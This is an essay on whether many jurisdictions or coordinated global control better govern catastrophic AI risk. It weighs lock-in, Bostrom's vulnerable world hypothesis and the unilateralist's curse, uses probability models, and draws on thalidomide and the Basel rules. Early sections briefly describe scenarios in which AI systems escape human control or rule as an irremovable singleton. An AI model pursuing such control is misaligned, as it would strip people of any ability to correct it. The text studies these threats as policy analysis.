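# Many Jurisdictions or Coordinated Control: Governing Catastrophic AI Risk Without Permanent Rule

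## The two dangers and the terms of the dispute

AI governance means making rules for artificial intelligence and getting people to follow them. Part of it concerns harms too large to repair, and people who take such harms seriously disagree about how many governments should hold the power to prevent them. Under *jurisdictional pluralism*, many governments make and enforce their own rules, and people and firms can move between jurisdictions. Under *coordinated control*, states agree on rules for dangerous AI or impose them across borders, and enforce them everywhere that matters.

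A world of many governments makes it hard for one bad political order to spread everywhere and last. It also lets a developer whose own country forbids a dangerous project move it to another. Coordinated control prevents this, but whoever enforces it needs power in every country, and nobody may be able to take that power back. *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that a single world government would ease most of the large threats to humanity's survival, but that a stable, tyrannical one with mass surveillance would itself be such a threat.

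### Permanent rule

*Permanent rule*, or lock-in, means a political order that its subjects and outsiders can no longer correct or remove. Three writers have shaped the idea, and their terms differ slightly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton can be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

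A singleton is not necessarily permanent rule. No outsider is strong enough to remove it, but its subjects might still correct it if they elect its leaders and their votes count. It becomes permanent rule only if its subjects also lose the ability to correct it. Bostrom says merely that surveillance and other security technology might bring this about.

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about tyranny. On the site Econlib (2005) he pointed out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long (Hitler's fell in under thirteen years) and asked whether this was inherent or an accident. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours uses the name *stable totalitarianism* for a regime that enforces the complete subservience of its population and stays in power for centuries or millennia. In a later Econlib post (2008) Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government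 will arise within the next thousand years and then last a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. The two estimates are close, since 5 per cent spread evenly over ten centuries is about half a per cent for each. Caplan and 80,000 Hours both admit that their figures are guesses.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's long-term future, puts such a regime in the same class as extinction. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three outcomes in that class: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A summary on the EA Forum describes his *enforced dystopia* as an unrecoverable dystopia that some of its inhabitants want and the rest have to live in. It is often totalitarian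 but need not be.

Permanent rule is a broader term than any of these, because it leaves open how bad the order is. Founders who are sincere and have no wish to be tyrants can still be wrong about what is good, and an order that nobody can correct preserves their mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a world government could form, either because one country or coalition outgrows everyone else combined or because the major powers agree to stronger global institutions so that they can stop racing each other. With no rival states left, its constitution could last an extremely long time.

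### Catastrophic AI risk

*Catastrophic AI risk* here covers two things: people losing control of AI systems, and people using AI to kill on a mass scale.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition, in which at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. In the first case, people recover but suffer terrible losses. If regaining control is impossible, people may survive but do not recover, and the paper's expected outcomes range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

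The likelihood of both dangers is still disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. On mass-casualty misuse, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out does not show that the models would have helped.

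Permanent rule and AI catastrophe both count as irreversible, though not in quite the same way. Under permanent rule, people survive but have no means of changing course. The same is true of loss of control in its worst form, and the two dangers can even be one event, since an AI system that runs the world and that nobody can remove is a singleton. A mass-casualty attack is irreversible for those it kills, but the survivors may rebuild, so it is irreversible for civilisation only if it kills nearly everyone or if recovery fails.

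Small yearly risks also matter more when the outcome is irreversible, unlike a single country's fall into dictatorship, from which it can recover. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, arguing against world government for the Cato Institute, imagines a democratic world state with a 1 per cent chance each year of succumbing to dictatorship, and gives it a 37 per cent chance of doing so within a century. That is actually its chance of surviving the century as a democracy (0.99^100), and its chance of succumbing is about 63 per cent. The risk of an AI catastrophe with the same yearly odds would accumulate in the same way. Nobody knows whether the odds would stay constant, as the calculation assumes, but it shows why people on both sides care about risks that look tolerable in any one year.

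### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) also makes a widely cited argument for strong worldwide powers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, so the present strategy amounts to hoping that the urn holds no black one.

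Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an illustration. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass and batteries, and somebody would have used it. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make.

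The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three parts:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
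2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately set this threshold below extinction, at a level of harm where even people who distrust surveillance or prize national sovereignty might accept drastic change. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

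Bostrom's black balls include weapons that any fanatic can build, technology that gives powerful states a reason to strike first, technology that tempts a great many people into small harms that add up, and technology with a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people would miss. Both halves of catastrophic AI risk fit this scheme. AI that let a small group engineer a plague would be the fanatic's weapon. Bostrom says in a note that a race to build superintelligence belongs with the incentives of powerful actors, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks.

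He considers four ways to stabilise such a world. Halting invention altogether would, in his view, be a catastrophe of its own, although holding back particular dangerous lines of research makes sense. Changing people's motives would do little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how few such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. That leaves policing and global governance. He imagines policing at full strength as a tag with cameras and microphones around everyone's neck, with software monitoring the feed. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Yet even perfect policing at home would not stop another state from racing, striking first or declining to police its own people.

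Bostrom imagines a biotechnology with which one malicious person could kill billions. If a single country then refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, it would endanger everyone else. He calls such a country "delinquent" and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. It is similar to a *permissive host*, a jurisdiction that allows AI work which others forbid or restrict. But the threat in Bostrom's example can come entirely from the country's own citizens. In *regulatory arbitrage*, a developer moves an activity, or just its legal form, to a jurisdiction with weaker rules. A permissive host can therefore endanger the world even if none of its own citizens would have started the project.

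Bostrom concedes that surveillance on this scale could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. A global institution able to impose its will on any nation would also be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Building the system early and leaving it on standby would not remove the problem, because it would still offer what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" if it fell into the wrong hands. Waiting is also risky, because international agreements can take decades and a newly discovered vulnerability might leave only hours or days to act. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, but leaves open how well they would work in practice. He reaches no overall verdict, but claims that the hypothesis gives a reason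 for stronger global governance, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The power Bostrom has in mind must be able to prevent great-power war, suppress arms races and regulate the most dangerous technologies. It is narrower than a world government because it need not make states cooperate on anything else, so coordinated control could exist without a singleton. But it is also more alarming, because the hypothesis does not require it to be legitimate. Bostrom accepts that, as far as his argument goes, one dominant superpower imposing its scheme on everyone else in an emergency would theoretically be enough.

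In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin near-inevitable even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses and thinks that a person's place on it drives much of what they believe about how to govern the world. Somin objects to world government as a remedy, arguing that a few major powers can settle most global problems among themselves. His example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which curbed pollution that damages the ozone layer. This objection does not apply to coordinated control, which a handful of powers could also run.

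Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, disputes the assumption that the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises some people into wanting destruction. If he is right, surveillance that became tyrannical would create the kind of people it was meant to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown.

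### Four kinds of exit

Arguments for pluralism depend heavily on the freedom to leave. The word *exit* can refer to at least four different acts, and an *exit right* is a protected freedom to perform one of them.

- A person leaves a state. Somin calls this foot voting and thinks it beats the ballot box, since one vote almost never changes an election while an emigrant really does change the government they live under. Against a world government there would be nowhere else to go.
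- A firm moves its work to another state. Somin values this as well, because governments that compete for business have less room to impose excessive taxes and regulations. Where the regulation exists to stop a dangerous AI project, the same move is regulatory arbitrage.
- A region secedes from a state and makes its own laws.
- A state stays outside an international safety regime, or joins and later withdraws. One that has not joined is an *outsider state*.

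An argument for one of these does not automatically support the others. A refugee who crosses a border endangers nobody, but a laboratory that crosses it to continue a banned experiment may endanger everyone, including people in the country it left.

Suppose a treaty bans, everywhere, the training of AI systems to design pandemic viruses. The treaty also guarantees that an engineer who dislikes her government may emigrate to any country that will accept her. This guarantee needs its own clause because a dictatorship could comply fully with the ban and still stop people from leaving. Her employer may move its headquarters and all its lawful work, but the ban applies wherever it goes. If her province secedes, the new state inherits the ban. Member states may leave the treaty's research-sharing programme on a year's notice, but not the ban.

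### The position in late 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Now, at the end of the year, the strongest systems often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A few companies build these systems, the leading ones in the United States and China, and no binding worldwide rules limit what they may build. In February most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that a September summit between the American and Chinese presidents ended with warm words and a two-month extension of their trade truce. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and find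 that they no longer can, because the hardware has spread, algorithms have improved, or somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous model. It may be impossible to know when that point arrives, so Barnett recommends acting soon, with measures that keep restraint possible later and impose relatively small burdens today.

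## How the number of independent jurisdictions changes each risk

Arithmetic explains part of the disagreement about how many governments should hold power over AI. Suppose developers do AI work in *n* jurisdictions, called *hosts*. Over some long period, each host allows a global catastrophe with probability *p*, independently of the others. One catastrophe is enough to ruin everyone, so the world stays safe only if every host avoids one, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The total risk is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

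The risk of permanent rule, by contrast, falls as the number of jurisdictions, *n*, grows. Suppose that permanent rule requires every jurisdiction to come under a regime that its subjects cannot correct, because people in any jurisdiction that stayed free could help to correct the rest. If each jurisdiction comes under such a regime with independent probability *q*, the risk is q^n.

The table uses p = 2 per cent and q = 10 per cent. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

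| Jurisdictions (n) | Risk of catastrophe | Risk of permanent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | one in ten billion |
| 50 | 64% | practically zero |

Adding two governments to the first cuts the risk of permanent rule from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so a fourth can reduce it very little further. Each of the first few additional hosts adds nearly two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the safest number of jurisdictions on these figures is two. With p at 0.1 per cent, it would be three. For fifty hosts together to be as safe as a single host is alone, each would have to be about fifty times safer.

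Published estimates of AI risk mostly concern the whole world, so they do not give *p* directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from superintelligence. It also cites data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. If ten hosts contributed equally to a 15 per cent risk, each would account for about 1.6 per cent. Two per cent is therefore a reasonable value to use in the calculation, though this is not evidence that it is correct.

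### The unilateralist's curse

A host may allow a catastrophe through an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, cooling the planet by almost a degree. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the country with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

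In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an initiative and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. When the true value is negative, *p* is the probability that an agent's error is large enough to make the initiative look good, and the probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five.

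None of these agents is selfish or biased towards action. As the group grows, the average of their estimates becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, drifts further above the truth. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overvalued the goods most. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits eventually destroyed large areas of farmland.

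Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do that. The agents can pool their data and reasoning, although they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. Agents who cannot talk to each other can lower their own estimates by asking what the initiative is probably worth if theirs is the highest. In one worked example, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, one of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only on an estimate above 1. The agents can also keep their opinions and leave the decision to an existing law, a majority vote or even the tallest person in the group. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research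 on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws recreates the problem between nations, because the nation that thinks best of the initiative is the most likely to allow it. A nation that allows it may therefore be the most optimistic of fifty sincere governments rather than a reckless one. Voting can also fail. If four of five nations agree to abide by a vote and the fifth intends to go ahead regardless, the four may be justified in excluding the fifth, but excluding it does not stop it.

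The curse also applies when any one party can *block* an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that take effect only after every signatory ratifies them. If fifty states must all consent to an AI safety treaty and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing, the treaty has a 36 per cent chance of passing. So a unanimity rule could keep a good treaty from taking effect, for the same reason that fifty hosts are likely to produce a catastrophe.

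The main objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, despite their contemporaries' disapproval. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from prison to lost promotions. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also say the curse can be real even if it has done net good, because past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

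In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions usually cope. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the dangers. He makes exceptions for rare but extreme harms, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he thought all three applied to future AI, though not to the AI of 2016. These exceptions answer much of the historical objection as it applies to catastrophic risks, because the world would have survived if the choices made by the mavericks in the essay had failed. The objection still applies to permanent rule, because a world in which nobody can act against the consensus might need someone like Ellsberg and not have one.

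The curse in its strict form assumes that governments aim at the common good, but a commenter on the essay points out that they do not always. The arithmetic works either way, since *p* can cover greed and fear as well as error, but the remedies work less well when governments have other aims. Sharing evidence, for example, will not change the mind of a government that already knows the risk and accepts it because foreigners will bear most of the harm.

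### Weakest links and best shots

Economists reach the same contrast by asking how individual efforts combine. A *public good*, such as clean air, is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. The usual theory treats the amount of the good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to his 1983 article *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the *weakest-link* rule as X = min(x), which means that everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides. Under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides.

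The economist Scott Barrett applied this scheme to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives an example of each kind:

- Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. One capable country would do it for its own sake, and everyone else would be saved too.
- Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, the disease would still exist.
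- Slowing climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, so each is tempted to leave the work to others.

In the basic model, protection from an AI catastrophe is a weakest-link good, because one careless host undoes everyone else's care, but protection from permanent rule is a best-shot good, because one free country is enough. The best-shot assumption is rather optimistic, since a small free country surrounded by dictatorships might not be able to correct anything, or even to survive. In that case, the combined strength of the free countries would matter. With three states, if two that had fallen could overwhelm the third, the risk of permanent rule at q = 10 per cent would be 2.8 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, still well below the 10 per cent for a single government.

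Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because anyone who slacks off reduces what they themselves get as well and cannot rely on others to make up the difference. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

Barrett is less hopeful in *Global Disease Eradication*, which models countries that each decide how many of their people to vaccinate. A disease dies out in a country once the immunised share reaches 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people that one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R is about 6, so the required share is about 83 per cent, and the world is rid of polio only if the country with the lowest share reaches it. Sometimes every country will do its part once it trusts the others to do theirs. But sometimes the last country will not, because it weighs only its own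 benefit and its neighbours' success has already made it less likely to import the disease. Unless somebody can enforce eradication, it can then fail even though it would be worth far more to the world than it costs. Smallpox eradication returned about ninety times its cost, yet its first budget passed the World Health Organization by only two votes, and for seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

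AI could be a harder case than smallpox. The last jurisdiction that still permits some kind of AI work may gain business by holding out, whereas no country profits from keeping smallpox. It may also doubt that the danger exists. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover things people disagree about, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. Anomaly argues that the idea appeals because it concerns outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their morals. Everyone would rather avoid a catastrophe, but a government that thinks a particular AI project is harmless will not see a ban on it as a benefit.

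Finding out how to make AI safe is closer to a best-shot good, because a method that works can spread from one laboratory to all the others. More independent hosts could therefore reduce *p* by making more attempts. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, see two obstacles: states and companies may wait for others to pay for the research, and some safety methods also make AI more capable, which gives countries a reason not to share them. Even if a method is available to every host, it protects the world only if the most careless host uses it.

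### When hosts fail together or influence each other

Both formulas assume that hosts fail independently. Suppose instead that with probability *c* some common cause makes all of them fail at once. For catastrophe, it might be a flaw that every developer's safety tests miss. For permanent rule, it might be a war or pandemic after which governments everywhere keep their emergency powers. The risks become:

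- catastrophe: c + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − p)^n]
- permanent rule: c + (1 − c)q^n

With c = 1 per cent, the risk of catastrophe among ten hosts rises only from 18 to 19 per cent. The risk of permanent rule among three governments rises elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, and adding more governments cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

That calculation adds the common cause to the existing risks. If the common cause instead accounts for half of each host's original 2 per cent, the risk of catastrophe among ten hosts falls from 18 per cent to about 11, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together, and one catastrophe is as bad as ten. Correlation can therefore lower the risk of catastrophe in a plural world, but it always weakens the protection against permanent rule.

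Governments that look independent may rely on the same models and suppliers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, tracks 185 government-backed projects meant to build national AI capability. Of the 25 model projects that disclose what they build on, 14 use Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. Llama models are *open-weight*, which means anyone with suitable hardware can download their trained parameters and run them. The chip designer NVIDIA supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A hidden flaw in a common base model could reach a dozen governments that each believed it had its own system. These figures show only that such a shared failure is possible, and they don't provide a value for *c*.

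Hosts also change each other's behaviour, so *p* may depend on *n*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, raises the risk of catastrophe because racers put winning ahead of safety. If competition among ten hosts raised each one's risk from 2 to 3 per cent, the total would rise from 18 to 26 per cent. The risk could also fall. In the game-theoretic model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, it is in a state's own interest to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends on the capability gap between rivals. Rivals who all believed the risk was that high might stop without being forced to. Whether they did would depend on how accurately each government judged the danger, so the unilateralist's curse would apply again.

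### Hosts that cannot build dangerous AI

Most governments could not currently cause an AI catastrophe even if they tried, so the risk depends on the number of places able to build dangerous AI, not the number of governments. If there are *k* such places, each with an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2 per cent, the risk would be 4 per cent if two states were capable and 98 per cent if all of the world's roughly 190 states were.

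The size of *k* depends on which jurisdictions count as capable. CNAS reports that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the *compute* for frontier AI, the processing power used to train and run the most advanced models, and that only a handful of countries can develop competitive ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found AI chips in public cloud data centres in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. With k = 24, the same 2 per cent gives a total risk of 38 per cent. That figure is too high for any danger that only a frontier model poses, because a country can have some training chips but far too few to develop such a model. It may be about right for a danger that needs less compute, such as a specialised model for designing pathogens. The number of capable jurisdictions can also grow. By June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects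 to train models from scratch below the frontier, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

It may be better to count companies than countries. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If these companies largely decide for themselves, each is a separate chance of disaster. But it makes more sense to count the country if its government sets and enforces strict rules for all its companies, because they then share a regulator.

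The number of places able to build dangerous AI (*k*) and the number of independent governments (*n*) are separate variables, though the table at the start of this section treats them as one. If a province secedes, there is one more government but perhaps no new place that can train a frontier model. If chips become cheaper, *k* rises and *n* stays the same. A world government would reduce *n* to one without closing any laboratories, and if it supervised them badly, it would leave most of the risk of catastrophe in place and add the risk of permanent rule. Fifty governments with only two capable places among them would face a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and practically no risk of permanent rule, and no row of the table has both risks that low.

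### When one captured state can subdue the rest

That result depends on free countries remaining able to resist. Advanced AI might change this, for instance if a small lead let one state improve its systems faster than anyone else and so gain military dominance. Permanent rule would then follow if any one of the k capable states fell, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. If every jurisdiction is capable, this is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same form as for catastrophe. At q = 10 per cent, the risk is 10 per cent with one jurisdiction, 27 per cent with three and 65 per cent with ten. In this case freedom is also a weakest-link good, and adding jurisdictions raises the risk of both catastrophe and permanent rule.

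Nobody knows whether AI will give one state that much power, so it makes sense to attach a probability *d* to it. The risk of permanent rule is then

d[1 − (1 − q)^k] + (1 − d)q^n.

A single world government would carry a risk of 10 per cent, on the generous assumption that it is no more likely to fall than any one state. Three capable states are safer than the world government as long as *d* is below about 37 per cent, while fifty capable states are safer only if *d* is below about 10 per cent. If only two of the fifty states are capable, the limit rises to about 53 per cent. In this model, someone who fears permanent rule above all therefore has a reason to want few states that can build the most powerful AI, even while wanting many governments. Keeping that number at two would require some control over the other forty-eight.

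## How separate regulators expose and correct each other's mistakes

A government's chance of making a terrible mistake can fall as regulators learn, and they learn faster when they don't all follow the same rule. Suppose two jurisdictions adopt different rules for the same activity, and people in one fare visibly worse. Officials, journalists or voters compare the two and work out that the rule made the difference. The jurisdiction with the worse rule then copies the better one or drops its own. Under a single regulator, people can see that something went wrong, but not whether another rule would have prevented it.

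Separate regulators can correct each other's mistakes only under four conditions. The world must survive the mistake, or nobody will be left to learn from it. Other regulators must be able to see the harm, which they cannot do if companies can hide their accidents. They must also be able to tell that the mistaken rule caused the harm, rather than wealth, luck or the many other differences between countries. Finally, at least one jurisdiction must have avoided the mistake, so that the others have a better result to copy.

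Rare disasters are hard to attribute even when people survive them. Suppose one country's AI rules leave a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and another's leave 1 per cent. Over twenty years, there is a 55 per cent chance that neither country has an accident, and nobody can tell whose rules are better. If exactly one of them has an accident, there is a nearly one-in-three chance that it is the country with the safer rules. Near misses happen more often, so regulators who collect reports of them can learn sooner.

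### Thalidomide and the drug lag

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in October 1957. It later went on sale in dozens of countries, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the safety data poor and kept asking for more, especially after a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked the drug to nerve damage. She did not yet know about the birth defects. She had still not approved the drug in November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew it after doctors had connected it with babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

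Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where doctors had given out samples and some families had got the drug abroad. West Germany had about four million births in the four years of sales, so the drug injured roughly one child in 800 there. At that rate, the United States, with over four million births a year, would have had about 5,000 injured children for each year the drug was on sale. The real number would have depended on how many pregnant women took it.

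The comparison was unusually easy to make because the injuries were obvious at birth and otherwise very rare, and new cases dwindled within a year of the withdrawal. In 1962 Congress tightened American law by requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Britain, which had no official review of drug safety, set up a committee in 1963 to provide one.

The stricter American rule then did harm of its own, which a comparison with Britain revealed. In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay he called the *drug lag*. His most serious example was beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart. He estimated that giving them to people who had survived a heart attack could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year.

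A Norwegian trial published in 1981 makes that figure plausible. Of 939 survivors who took a placebo, 152 (16.2 per cent) died, compared with 98 (10.4 per cent) of the 945 who took the beta-blocker timolol. The drug therefore saved about 58 lives per thousand patients over an average of 17 months. At that rate, treating about 170,000 new patients a year would save 10,000. The FDA approved timolol for this use later in 1981. The evidence before the trial was weaker, so part of the lag was spent waiting for proof. Britain's speed also did harm. Practolol, one of the beta-blockers it had allowed, damaged some patients' eyes and killed others, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975.

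Doctors could identify the children whom thalidomide had injured, but nobody could identify the Americans who died because they couldn't get beta-blockers, as their deaths looked like ordinary heart disease. The harm from excessive caution showed up only in statistics, and it was much easier to see because another country had allowed the drugs. A worldwide ban on some kind of AI would hide its harm in the same way, since there would be no country where people could see what the banned systems might have achieved.

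### How the Basel rules spread a mistake

In 1988 bank regulators on the Basel Committee, whose members now come from 28 jurisdictions, set a common international minimum for bank *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The committee wanted to make banking more stable and put international banks on an equal footing. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) argues that the rule instead helped to turn an American mortgage crisis into a global one.

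The basic requirement was 8 per cent, but it varied with the supposed riskiness of what the bank held. Before the crisis, $1,000 in each of these assets required the following capital:

| Asset | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Loan to a business | $80 |
| Home mortgage | $40 |
| Highly rated securities backed by mortgages | $16 |
| Government bonds | $0 |

The $40 of capital that supported a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of mortgage-backed securities, and banks all over the world had the same reason to buy them. Then lenders began making *subprime* mortgages, loans to people with poor credit. Rating agencies gave securities backed by these loans the same high ratings as before, so banks could earn more by taking greater risks without holding more capital. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, investors who had been lending to banks against these securities refused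 to renew the loans. Banks had to sell, and the risk models that regulators had encouraged or required led them all to sell at once, so prices collapsed.

Romano's evidence comes partly from institutions outside the Basel system. On average, banks held more mortgage-backed securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, both in amount and as a share of their holdings. The large institutions that failed outside the United States were banks under Basel rules. Romano concludes that investors without the Basel incentive did not think these securities worth buying.

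That explanation fits, but it is not the only one. Banks also held the securities because they had created them and not yet sold them, and two of the most famous failures, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks. Romano accepts that banks imitate each other even without common rules, partly because a government is more likely to rescue many failing banks than one. On this account, the Basel rules determined what they imitated. American regulators could also have demanded more capital on their own, but did not. Not every common rule pushes banks in the same direction, and Romano thinks a simple limit on borrowing, which ignores what a bank buys, would have been much less dangerous.

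Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes keeping the Basel system but allowing exceptions. A country could propose replacing a common rule, for instance by using a simple borrowing limit instead of the risk-based requirement. Other members would review the proposal and, if they approved it, keep monitoring its effect on the global financial system. If the risk rose, they would withdraw permission. Otherwise the country would continue, and everyone could compare its results with their own. Romano also wants experiments within countries. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed a restriction on short selling (betting that a price will fall) for a random selection of shares. This did not do the harm that company managers had predicted, and the commission changed the rule.

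In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) propose requiring banks to hold more capital if their profits or share prices move most closely with the rest of the sector. Each bank could then choose the cheapest way to become less similar to the others.

But competition between regulators can also weaken rules. Coffee argues in *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation* that some countries profit by running "financial casinos", because they gain the business while others pay for the crash. The American insurer AIG took dangerous risks through an unregulated British subsidiary, and in 2008 the US government had to support it with $182.5 billion in loans. In *Regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma found strong evidence that banks had moved funds to markets with fewer regulations. The effect was significantly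 stronger where the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so lawless havens were not the main explanation.

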